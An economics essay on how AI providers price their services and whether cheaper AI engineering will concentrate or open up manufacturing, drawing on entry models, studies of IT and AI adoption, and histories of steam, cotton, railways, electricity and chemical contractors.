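Most companies pay for AI by subscription or by the token. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), described the company's workplace subscriptions and usage charges, and said new payment models would follow as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy systems. "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created," she wrote on 18 January. Efrati described the plan more bluntly in *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*. In her statement, Friar didn't give rates or say which customers would have to accept such terms.

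By August 2026, OpenAI had begun letting some customers pay only when its AI did the job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* describes the trial as unconfirmed and limited to customer service, where solved problems are easy to count. Salesforce first charged $2 for each conversation with its customer-service agent, whether or not it helped, and later added a charge of about 10 cents for each action. In a survey by the research firm Futurum, 43 percent of buyers preferred to pay for what they use and 27 percent for results.

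Charging for results is harder in engineering. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that it can be hard to tell whether the AI or the customer's own work produced a saving. Narayanan and Kapur add that both sides can manipulate the measure of results. If an AI provider were paid for every kilogram it removed from a turbine blade, it might propose light blades that wear out early, and the manufacturer might not find out for years.

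These ways of charging don't exactly match the two fees in Athey and Scott Morton's model. A turbine maker that spends $20 million on tokens to design a turbine pays the same whether it sells ten turbines or a hundred. The AI provider calls this a usage charge, but it is a fixed cost for the manufacturer, so it limits the number of manufacturers as an access fee would. Only a charge for each turbine sold works like the model's usage fee.

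A licence that takes a percentage of sales falls in between. In the example with 100 manufacturers, a 10 percent royalty would leave each with 10 percent less to cover its fixed costs, so the number of manufacturers would fall to 90. But a newcomer might prefer a royalty to a large upfront fee, because it would pay nothing before its first sale.

### What competition authorities could do

Athey and Scott Morton's results imply that an authority that limits fees has to limit both fees. This would be difficult because the authority would need to know what an AI model costs to run, and providers could call the same charge a subscription, a minimum order or a royalty. If the authority set the fees close to running costs, providers could not recover the cost of training the next model. Athey and Scott Morton accept that strict limits could discourage innovation, and name open-weight models and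 new competitors as other ways to restrain a dominant provider.

An authority could make switching easier instead. Narayanan and Kapur argue that, before lock-in becomes widespread, governments should set rules on interoperability and on customers' right to take their data with them. For a turbine maker, that data would have to include the record of design decisions and test results, because another provider couldn't continue the work from the finished drawings alone. Narayanan and Kapur also think that the US and British authorities have so far looked mainly at chips, cloud computing and models, and should pay more attention to the products built on them.

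Exclusive deals over data may matter more in engineering than in other uses of AI. If the largest engine maker gave one provider sole access to its service records, no other provider could train an equally good model. The OECD lists exclusive data partnerships among the main risks to competition. But a provider may agree to install sensors in a foundry only if its competitors can't use the data straight away. A competition authority could limit exclusive access to two or three years, long enough for the provider to recover its costs.

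The Herfindahl index is little help to an authority when an AI provider buys a single manufacturer. *The Inference Bottleneck* models a provider that competes with its own customers and can harm them without raising its price, for example by slowing their service. The provider has less reason to do this if customers can easily switch providers. An authority could therefore approve the purchase of a turbine maker if several other providers had good engineering models. If only one provider had them, the authority could block the purchase or require the provider to give other makers the same model at the same time. Checking that the provider complied would be difficult, since rival makers might never learn that a better version existed.

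Gertz and Kilcrease want the US government to publish guidance on how much concentration it will accept in each part of the AI industry. They also recommend supporting American open-weight models and restricting Chinese ones where the security risk justifies it. Those restrictions could make manufacturers pay more for AI until American models caught up. The OECD warns that acting too early may hold back innovation, while acting too late may leave authorities unable to undo the concentration.

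## Does cheaper design bring in new manufacturers or favour the largest?

If competition keeps the price of AI low, a manufacturer will spend less on engineering before its first sale, and more companies will be able to enter the market. But the cost of connecting AI to a company's software and retraining its engineers, like a fee for access to the AI, is hardest on small companies and so favours the largest. Suppose this cost is $20 million for any company, and the AI cuts production costs by 2 percent. A company that spends $5 billion a year on production saves $100 million a year and recovers the $20 million in about ten weeks. One that spends $50 million a year saves $1 million a year and needs 20 years.

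### A simple model of entry

Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product each year, and n identical firms each decide how much to make. More firms mean a lower price. In the standard model of this kind, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm keeps 1/n of its sales after paying for production. Its sales are S/n, so it has S/n² left to cover its fixed cost, F. Firms enter until this only just covers the fixed cost:

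S/n² = F, so n = √(S/F)

If total market sales (S) are 10,000 and each firm's fixed cost (F) is 100, the market has room for 10 firms. Each sells 1,000 and has 100 left after variable costs, which just covers its fixed cost. If AI cuts F to 25, there is room for 20 firms, each of which sells 500 and has 25 left. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, falls from 1,000 to 500.

In a model where each new firm takes sales from the others and pushes down the price, the fixed cost has to fall by three quarters to double the number of firms. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, where the markup is constant, the same cut would quadruple the number. An access fee could cancel the increase in either model.

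Customers benefit from the extra firms because the markup, n/(n − 1), falls from 1.11 to 1.05. Each of the 20 firms only just covers its fixed cost, as each of the 10 did before, so the manufacturers are no better off.

The effect also depends on how much of the fixed cost is design. If AI makes design free, the market has room for 22 firms when design accounted for 80 of the original fixed cost of 100, and 11 when it accounted for 20.

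### Sutton's argument about quality

The economist John Sutton argued in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* that firms partly choose their fixed costs. A turbine maker can spend just enough to design a turbine that works, or much more to design one that burns less fuel. If power companies prefer the efficient turbine, other makers must match the spending or lose sales. When AI makes engineering cheaper, turbine makers may therefore buy more of it instead of saving money. If all 20 firms in the example raised their spending from 25 back to 100, only 10 could survive.

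A simple version of Sutton's model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose buyers choose whichever product offers the most quality for its price, and a firm has to spend β percent more on design to raise quality by 1 percent. The number of firms is then given by

(n − 1)²/n = β/2

This formula doesn't include the size of the market or the price of engineering. If β is 4.5, there are four firms, and if S is 10,000, each spends 625 on design. If AI lets them get four times as much engineering for their money, no new firms enter and the four still spend 625 each. Their products become 36 percent better, and customers get the gain.

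AI could even reduce the number of firms if it made further improvements easier to find. If this lowered β from 4.5 to 2.67, the market would have room for only three firms, because each would have more to gain by outspending the others. But if customers cared little about quality, firms would have no reason to spend more, and the simple entry model would apply.

Historical evidence is consistent with Sutton's argument. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) found that concentration among US companies rose more in industries that invested more heavily in research and IT. In manufacturing and mining, it rose mainly before the 1970s. This is a correlation, and large companies may also spend more on research because they can afford it.

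### What earlier information technology did

The price of computing has fallen greatly, and how this affected concentration is a partial guide to the effect of AI. Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, attributed much of the rise in US concentration to proprietary IT, the systems that companies develop for their own use. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2018), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, found that larger French firms used IT more intensively than smaller ones in the same industry.

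*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proposes that IT helps a company copy the methods of its best site to its other sites. For example, if a company makes a part for $80 at one foundry and $100 at another, and IT lets it transfer half of the difference, the second foundry's cost falls to $90. A company with only one foundry has no other site to copy from, so IT helps large companies more.

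Brynjolfsson and colleagues used confidential US Census data on about 5,000 firms from 2004 to 2013. The average firm had sales of $1.1 billion and 77 sites. When a firm spent 10 percent more on IT per worker, its sales were about 1 percent higher for the same number of employees. Over five-year periods, the difference was only about 0.2 percent. The gain in sales was clear only among the larger firms.

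A company may buy more computers because it is growing, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each firm's IT spending from the share of desk jobs in its industry in 2000. They estimated that 10 percent more IT per worker raises sales by about 6 percent and has no clear effect on employment. The sales estimate is surprisingly large, since removing the effect of growth on IT spending should have made it smaller. The method also compares different industries instead of following each firm over time, and industries with many desk jobs may have grown for other reasons. The result is therefore only weak evidence that IT caused the growth.

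Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a correlation between IT spending and concentration itself. Across 815 industries, a doubling of IT spending was associated with a rise of about 6 percent in the Herfindahl index of concentration, for example from 1,000 to 1,060. Differences in IT spending accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in how concentration changed.

They did not estimate the effect separately for manufacturing, where the general trends are mixed. In the average manufacturing industry, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen but their share of employment hasn't, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in slides from July 2025 that the average manufacturer has become smaller. The link between IT and firm size was stronger in services. This makes sense if the gain comes from copying methods between sites, because a retailer may have thousands of shops while a steelmaker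 has a few mills.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the trend, because large companies have more data, more money for computing and more specialists. Their IT data end in 2013, so this is a forecast.

### The San Francisco Fed's study of AI

More recent data give less reason to expect rising concentration. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares AI use with changes in concentration and markups among listed US companies in almost 90 industries. It measures AI use by the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. The table shows the changes associated with a rise in AI hiring that is one standard deviation larger, roughly the typical difference between industries.

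| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | 8.1 percentage points higher | 0.1 points higher |
| Herfindahl index | 30% higher | 0.6% higher |
| Average markup | 5.3% higher | 4.2% higher |

In the later period, the link with concentration is too small to distinguish from zero, but the link with markups remains. Job advertisements have probably become a worse measure of AI use, because a manufacturer that rents a general model may not need to hire AI specialists. This may explain part of the weakening in the link with concentration.

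Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a firm pays a fixed cost to start using AI, so the most productive firms, which are also the largest, adopt it first. Suppose the largest firm in an industry sells 40 units and four smaller ones sell 15 each. If the largest firm adopts AI and raises its sales to 48, its share rises from 40 to 44 percent. If the smaller firms then adopt AI and sell 18 each, its share falls back to 40 percent.

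In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. Because about 18 percent of US firms already do, Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce the share of sales going to the largest tenth of firms. This holds even if large firms can improve the AI with their own data. But the simulated version of today's economy has an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, almost exactly at the peak, so a small error in the assumptions could change the forecast. Estimates of the adoption rate also depend heavily on the survey. Firooz and colleagues cite a survey of senior executives in four countries that put the rate at about 70 percent.

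Markups can rise while concentration falls. In the model, cheaper AI cuts its users' costs more than their prices, so the average markup keeps rising. If AI instead becomes easier to adopt, the average markup rises at first, then falls as smaller firms with lower markups gain sales. Firooz and colleagues think the data fit cheaper AI better, since markups rose with AI use in both periods. They calculate that a subsidy of about 3 percent of AI users' sales would raise welfare the most, reducing the largest firms' share but raising the average markup.

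The model describes how small manufacturers might catch up with large ones, but it can't show whether AI brings in new manufacturers, because it keeps the number of goods producers fixed. Its "new adopters" are existing firms that start to use AI. In the model, AI lowers the cost of making each unit but not the cost of designing a product before the first sale.

### Which firms use AI

The forecast of falling concentration depends on AI spreading to smaller firms, which has been slow so far. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the spring of 2026, compared with 32 percent of firms with 100 to 249 employees and less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly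 among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* uses data from the same survey and shows that the gap remained in August.

Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function, so a machine shop that uses AI only to write emails counts as a user.

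*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers use AI less than companies in finance, information and professional services. Across all industries, 52 percent of businesses that use AI use it for sales and marketing, while production, distribution and purchasing are among the least common uses. The Census Bureau received 117,000 responses to these questions, but from only about a tenth of the businesses it contacted. Since most AI use in 2026 has little to do with the cost of designing or making a product, it is too early to expect much effect on the number of manufacturers.

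*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that, among the listed US companies it studied, the top 5 percent by revenue in each industry were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. But among the companies that adopted it, larger ones used it less per employee. A small company that uses AI for most of its engineering could therefore gain more from it than a large one where only a few departments use it.

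Successful companies may also adopt AI because they have money to spend. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports a link between AI use and a company's market value relative to its assets. The link is much weaker when each company is compared with itself in earlier years, which suggests that high value often comes before AI adoption.

Comparable figures for large and small energy companies are hard to find. Size may also matter less for some of them. A utility with a regional monopoly can't take customers from its neighbours by using AI better, although power producers in a competitive market can.

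### AI and robots in factories

The most detailed evidence on AI in manufacturing concerns systems from before ChatGPT. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census surveys of US factories for 2017 and 2021 with records of their performance. These factories used AI for tasks such as spotting defects in pictures of finished products.

AI made factories less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3 percent lower productivity, after controlling for many other differences between factories. McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of AI itself, and estimated a loss of about 44 percent. They stress that the larger estimate applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the right skills, not those already well prepared for it. Factories that adopted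 AI also held more unfinished goods, invested more in robots and cut jobs.

Early adopters that survived this period later grew faster than other manufacturers. The survivors may not be typical, because the comparison excludes factories that adopted AI and then closed.

Younger firms did better with AI than older ones. Among younger factories, greater AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity over the four years. Older factories lost more, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. This favours newcomers, who have no old routines to disrupt. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) had already found that younger firms were more likely to use AI than older ones of the same size in the same industry.

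However, large companies have an advantage that a start-up with one factory can't get. When one factory in a company used AI, the company's other factories were about 40 percent more productive per worker, even if they didn't use it themselves. McElheran and colleagues treat this as a spillover within the company. The figure is so large that it is better evidence that such benefits exist than of their size.

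Older evidence suggests that manufacturers that adopt robots take sales from other manufacturers. In a 2020 study of 55,390 French manufacturers, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that only 598 had bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. They grew while their competitors shrank. Companies that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of the difference. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has raised the largest manufacturers' share of sales.

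### Machine parts and steel

The effect of cheaper design on an industry depends partly on how large a plant must be to run efficiently. If a plant has to supply a tenth of the market to keep its costs down, the market can support at most ten such plants, even if design is free.

Experience can protect established firms too. Suppose the cost of making a part falls by 20 percent each time a company's total past output doubles. A newcomer with an eighth of the leader's past output is three doublings behind, so its costs are almost twice as high. If AI could teach the newcomer as much as two of those doublings would, its costs would be only 25 percent higher than the leader's. The AI would need data to do this, and the leader has good reason to keep its records private.

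Product variety limits the spending race that Sutton described. In a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), he used the example of flowmeters, which measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe. Manufacturers spend heavily on research, but customers need many types of flowmeter. A company that greatly improves one type wins few customers from makers of other types, so the industry has room for many firms.

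Machine parts resemble flowmeters in this respect. A shop can start with a few machine tools and may make brackets one week and pump housings the next. Suppose starting a shop costs $1 million, including $400,000 for engineering, programming the machines and learning to estimate prices. If AI cuts that $400,000 to $100,000, the total falls to $700,000, and the entry model predicts about 20 percent more shops. Customers usually supply the drawings and want parts that match the drawings, so a shop gains little by spending far more on engineering than its competitors.

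AI for machine shops must also handle small orders and frequent changes. McElheran and colleagues distinguish between factories that make products to order and those that produce for stock based on forecasts. Earlier prediction software worked best in factories that made large volumes of a few products, so machine shops had little reason to buy it. AI that can read a new drawing and program a machine tool would suit them much better. If it becomes widely available, machine shops are likely to stay numerous, but competition will force them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

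In steel, by contrast, cheaper design would have little effect on entry. Suppose a new mill costs $3 billion, including $150 million for engineering. Cutting the engineering cost by three quarters reduces the total by less than 4 percent, and the entry model predicts only 2 percent more mills, so a market with five mills would still have five. Much of the steel builders buy comes in standard grades, so they choose it mainly by price and delivery.

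AI that helps to run a mill is worth more to a large steelmaker than to a small one. If better furnace control saves $3 a tonne, a mill that makes 3 million tonnes a year saves $9 million, while one that makes 300,000 tonnes saves $900,000, though both pay for similar sensors and software. The larger mill also collects more data on how its furnaces behave. For special products whose customers value small improvements, such as the steel in transformer cores, steelmakers may put what they save on engineering into more research, as Sutton's argument predicts.

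New steelmakers would have a much better chance if AI helped engineers design a smaller mill that was just as efficient. Smaller mills have helped new steelmakers before. Electric furnaces that melt scrap let companies make steel in much smaller plants than those built around blast furnaces. Nucor, then a small maker of steel joists, opened its first such mill in 1969 and is now the largest steelmaker in the United States.

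## Who gained from steam, railways and electricity

Electric furnaces helped small companies enter steelmaking, but steam, railways and electricity changed many industries at once, as AI may. Catalini uses their history to argue that the suppliers of such technologies keep little of the value. Judging that claim requires knowing how many firms supplied each technology, how many used it and who kept the gain.

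### A third of the coal saved

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. The older Newcomen engine heated and cooled its cylinder at every stroke. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot and the engine burned much less coal. The coal savings were especially valuable in Cornwall, where copper and tin mines had to pump out water and bring their coal by sea from Wales.

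Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, mostly sold engineering services. According to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001), they supplied drawings, supervision and a few important parts, all at cost. Each mine bought the other parts and built the engine house. The partners' profit came from a yearly premium equal to a third of the value of the coal the engine saved.

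Suppose a mine's Newcomen engine burned 940 tons of coal a year and a Watt engine did the same work with 340, roughly the ratio between the best Newcomen engine of 1772 and Watt's mature design. The Watt engine saved 600 tons a year. The mine owed Boulton and Watt a third of that saving, the value of 200 tons, and kept the value of the other 400, out of which it had to pay for the engine.

To calculate the premium, the partners had to estimate how much coal a Newcomen engine would have burned in the same mine. *Engine Dues* reconstructs the method for an engine installed at the Hallamanin mine in 1778. Watt took the coal records of three Newcomen engines at another mine and scaled them to an engine of the right size. A counter on the new engine recorded its strokes. The reconstruction gives a saving of about 196 tons a year and a premium of about £65, with coal at £1 a ton.

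Mine owners came to resent the arrangement. They owed the most in the wet winter months, when they produced the least ore, and learned the amount only afterwards. Boulton and Watt eventually fixed a yearly sum in each contract. This sum did not vary with an engine's use, so it worked more like the access fee in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Like Boulton and Watt before this change, an AI provider that charged for results would have to show what would have happened without its model.

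Boulton and Watt had no legal competitor for their type of engine, but they couldn't charge a mine more than the engine saved it, because the mine could go back to a Newcomen engine. Many factories could use water power instead. In 1800, Britain had about 120,000 horsepower of water power and 35,000 of steam, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003).

### Competition after 1800

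Some Cornish mines installed unlicensed copies of Watt's steam engine, and in 1799 the courts upheld his patent. Because of the ruling, the mines stopped ordering from Watt and his partner completely once the patent expired, although by then factories had become their main market.

Historians disagree about whether Watt's patent held back better engines. Nuvolari thinks it did, because the partners refused to license it to engineers such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a rival design in 1781. In *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, Bottomley (2021) argues that the partners were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, Selgin and Turner (2011) attribute the late arrival of high-pressure engines to other causes, including a widespread belief that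 they were too dangerous.

New engine makers did well after 1800. Edgar recounts in *A very able mechanic* that when Watt's son visited Leeds in 1802, he heard that Matthew Murray's rival firm was "making a great deal of Money". *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* puts the yearly cost of running either firm's engines at £24 to £25 per horsepower, with Murray's slightly cheaper.

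But steam power stayed expensive for decades despite competition. Crafts estimates that a horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 by 1850 and £4 by 1910, mainly because engineers learned to build safe, efficient engines that used higher-pressure steam.

Cornish mines developed more efficient steam engines without a dominant supplier. From 1811, mine managers published a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine, and Richard Trevithick did not patent his high-pressure pumping engine of 1812. By 1844, the average engine raised almost twice as much water per unit of coal as in the early 1820s. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they gained from better engines anywhere in the district, and engineers used the published results to win their next job. By contrast, turbine makers that compete for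 the same orders have much less reason to publish their failures.

### Cheap yarn and scarce weavers

Catalini writes that most of the value of steam went downstream, as yarn prices collapsed and cotton goods grew to about half of British exports by 1830. The export figure is about right (Spartacus Educational's *Cotton Industry* puts it at more than half), but steam wasn't the main reason yarn prices fell.

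Harley, in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, used old account books to trace the price of yarn. A pound of medium yarn fell from 122 pence in the early 1780s to 71 pence in the late 1790s because spinning machines had improved. Crafts notes that inventors had developed all the major textile machines for power sources other than steam, and estimates that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1800. Steam's effect was largest between 1850 and 1870, about 80 years after Watt's patent.

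The spinning machines are a closer parallel to cheap AI engineering than steam is, because they made one step of production much cheaper and left the next step, weaving, unchanged. Harley's figures show how much each step added to the price of a standard piece of cloth, in shillings adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Raw cotton | Spinning | Weaving | Price of the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
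| 1782–1785 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 | 49.0 |
| 1796–1800 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| 1806–1810 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 1826–1830 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9.8 |

In the early 1780s, spinning added five times as much to the price of cloth as weaving. By the late 1790s it added less, as expected from the weak-link argument. Weavers were scarce, and one manufacturer, William Radcliffe, recalled that their pay rose to five times its earlier level. High pay attracted other workers to the trade. After 1800, weavers' earnings fell, partly because the Napoleonic Wars disrupted exports, and from the 1820s power looms replaced many of them. Weavers therefore gained from cheap yarn for about 20 years.

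Most of the lasting gain from cotton-spinning machines went to people who bought cotton cloth. Richard Arkwright, who patented one of the machines, became very rich, but Samuel Crompton, who invented another, never made a fortune. After Arkwright's patent protection ended in the 1780s, competition pushed prices down, and Harley finds no sign of unusually high average profits in the following decades. The profit figures come from only three firms, but all three were highly successful, so profits across the industry were probably even lower.

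### The Pennsylvania Railroad and Standard Oil

There were far more railway customers than railway companies. A farmer often had only one line nearby, while a large company that shipped between major cities could choose among several. In the 1870s, this choice gave the oil refiner Standard Oil great power over the railroads.

In 1876, the Pennsylvania Railroad was the largest freight carrier in the world, and most of its oil traffic came from Standard Oil. Catalini describes how the two companies fell out when Empire Transportation, an affiliate of the railroad, began to refine oil itself. Standard's head, John D. Rockefeller, demanded that Empire stop, and moved his company's oil to other railroads when Empire didn't. To attract other shippers, the Pennsylvania cut its prices so far that it sometimes refunded more than the whole freight charge. A national rail strike in 1877 then drained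 the railroad's funds, and Standard bought Empire's assets. Within months, the Pennsylvania was paying Standard 20 cents for each barrel of crude oil it carried, even when the oil belonged to Standard's rivals.

Standard already had an advantage before this fight. According to Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, it had received rebates from railroads since 1868. In some later years it also received drawbacks, which were payments on its competitors' shipments. Suppose the official charge is $1 a barrel, and Standard gets a rebate of 30 cents on each barrel it ships and a drawback of 20 cents on each barrel its competitors ship. A competitor pays $1 a barrel. If Standard ships as much as its competitors combined, its net cost is 50 cents a barrel.

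The railroads also benefited from working with Standard Oil. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads had formed a cartel to keep freight prices high, and that Standard enforced it by shifting its oil shipments between them so that each kept its agreed share. In return, the railroads helped Standard buy other refineries and keep new ones out. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* is more sceptical of the usual account that rebates and below-cost prices built the monopoly.

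By about 1880, Standard Oil refined roughly 90 percent of American oil, which alone puts the Herfindahl index above 8,000. The railroads' weakness had helped Standard, one of their customers, become a monopolist, and it remained dominant until the Supreme Court upheld its break-up in 1911. AI providers could likewise earn low profits while concentration rises among manufacturers. If one turbine maker bought most of an AI provider's engineering services, it could demand a lower price than its competitors paid, or insist that the provider not serve them.

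### Private and social returns on railways

American railroads earned high returns at first. Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimate of 15 percent a year up to 1860, including indirect returns. Companies then built more track than the traffic could support, competition cut their profits, and many went bankrupt. Catalini writes that the financial panic of 1893 put more than 100 railroads into receivership. Trains continued to use the tracks, so customers still benefited after investors lost their money.

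Catalini puts the railroads' private return in 1890 at 3.5 percent a year and their social return, which counts the gains to everyone, at 48 percent. *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck, 2025) also gives a social return of 48 percent, but describes it as ten times the private return, which would make the private return nearer 5 percent. An earlier version of the research, summarised by BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago, gave a social return of 43 percent. The railroads captured 8 percent of that, or about 3.4 percent a year.

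The social return is so high because the estimate includes gains in manufacturing. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, found that productivity rose more in counties where railways gave manufacturers better access to markets. They also took into account that many manufacturers had been producing too little, so their extra output was worth more to the economy than it cost to produce. They concluded that US output in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railways, whereas earlier researchers had put the loss at about 3 percent.

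Catalini's conclusion depends heavily on which estimate is right. A gain of 3 percent of national output, which was about $12 billion, is worth $360 million a year, or 4.5 percent of the $8 billion of railroad capital. If the railroads earned another 3.4 percent for themselves, they kept about two fifths of the total gain. The newer estimate includes effects that the older ones left out, but the share the railroads kept is much less certain than the 8 percent figure suggests.

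Landowners clearly gained a great deal. In their working paper *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated that farmland would have been worth 64 percent less without railways, close to Catalini's figure of 60 percent. Land near a railway was scarce, like the foundries and grid connections in the argument for physical firms, and cheap transport made it more valuable.

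### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took so long to improve on this system. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the others. But companies had little reason to scrap old factories that still worked well, so most of these gains arrived about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

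Catalini writes that electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery rose from under 5 percent in 1899 to almost 80 percent three decades later, and David gives the same figure for 1899. Catalini adds that labour productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 5.1 percent a year "over roughly the same period". The faster rate belongs to the end of that period, as the economic historian Alexander Field reports 5.1 percent a year for 1919 to 1929, though he measures output relative to labour and capital combined rather than labour alone. David found that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s.

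Electric motors were especially useful to small manufacturers. A workshop that used steam needed a boiler, a coal store and someone to tend the fire, even if it had only two or three machines. With electricity, it could buy a small motor and pay only for the current it used. This is the strongest precedent for the hope that rented AI will let small firms do what only large ones could.

Large manufacturers gained too, because they could redesign whole factories around the new motors. Car makers did this early. More than 700 firms entered the American car industry, according to Catalini, but by 1941 only the Big Three and a few independents were left. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann found that concentration in US manufacturing as a whole rose mainly before the 1970s, so cheap power for small workshops didn't prevent it.

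Electricity supply became a monopoly in most places because a second network duplicates the cost of the first. Suppose wires for a town of 10,000 customers cost $10 million. A single company has to recover $1,000 from each customer. If two companies each wire every street and split the customers equally, they have to recover $2,000 from each. Large power stations also produced each unit of electricity more cheaply than small ones. In 1898, Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, proposed that states regulate prices and in return protect companies from competitors. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate electricity in 1907, and most other states followed.

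Regulation limited what power companies could earn, but not what their equipment suppliers could earn. General Electric and Westinghouse dominated the American market for generators and motors, and in 1896 they agreed to share patents. These equipment makers gained from every new power station, so they belong in the history of who gained from electricity, along with the companies that sold it. GE Vernova, now one of the three big turbine makers, used to be part of General Electric.

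### Six infrastructure industries

Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six industries that needed heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, competition or regulation left the builders with thin profits, and most of the value went to other businesses and their customers. Airlines typically keep only 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit, and the telecommunications crash around 2000 wiped out about $2 trillion of stock market value.

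Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, for example by charging them to move their data out, while TSMC became almost the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips. These two industries are the closest to AI, so the four-to-two pattern is less reassuring for manufacturers than it looks.

Narayanan and Kapur report a rival explanation from their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, who thinks railway, electricity and telecommunications companies kept so little mainly because governments regulated them. If Kshirsagar is right, AI providers could keep much more unless governments regulate them too. This explanation fits electricity well but American railways less well, because the railways' returns were already low in 1890 and federal regulators didn't gain clear power to set maximum freight charges until 1906.

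None of the older technologies could do its users' design work. Boulton and Watt came closest, since they sold drawings and left most of the building to others, but a mine that bought their engine still had to find the ore and work out how to dig it. A railroad could expand into refining, as the Pennsylvania Railroad's affiliate did, but its trains did none of the refining, and an electric motor turned a lathe the same way whatever the lathe was making. Suppliers of power and transport could overcharge their customers or compete with them, but they couldn't use trains or motors to absorb a customer's engineering knowledge and offer it to a competitor. An AI provider that learned from a foundry's records might be able to do that.

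## Industries that bought their designs from specialists

Some specialist suppliers have sold engineering knowledge for decades, carrying it from one customer to another in a way that steam engines and trains couldn't. After 1945, contractors designed chemical plants for companies that competed with each other. A few electronics firms supplied machine tool controllers, a few software firms supplied chip design programs, and equipment makers sold complete production lines for solar panels. These are the closest precedents for manufacturers that buy their engineering from an AI provider.

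These industries can also help test a hypothesis about how the cost of a plant affects the number of manufacturers. If a few specialists sell designs to everyone, many companies should be able to manufacture when plants are affordable, but only a few when plants are very expensive.

### Chemical engineering contractors

To make a chemical on a large scale, a company needs a process and a plant that can run it. The process specifies the raw materials, catalyst, temperature and pressure. Specialised engineering firms licensed processes to chemical companies, designed their plants, bought the equipment and managed construction.

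UOP, one of the best-known specialists, began as an effort to develop an alternative to a Standard Oil refining process. William Burton, a scientist at Standard Oil, had developed the first commercially successful process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, but the company was reluctant to invest in it. After Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, one of its successors used the process and licensed it to other refiners. Arora and Gambardella (2009), in *Implications for Energy Innovation from the chemical industry*, write that the high royalty led others to develop alternatives, and that one of these efforts became UOP. Independent refiners could then buy their technology from a company that didn't compete with them.

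By the 1980s, contractors such as Kellogg, Badger, Stone and Webster, Scientific Design, Lurgi and Haldor Topsoe engineered almost three quarters of the world's new chemical plants. Contractors granted about 35 percent of all licences for chemical processes, up from about 30 percent in the early 1960s, but most major new processes still came from the large oil and chemical companies. The contractors' strength was experience, because a firm that built similar plants for many clients learned more about those plants than any single client could.

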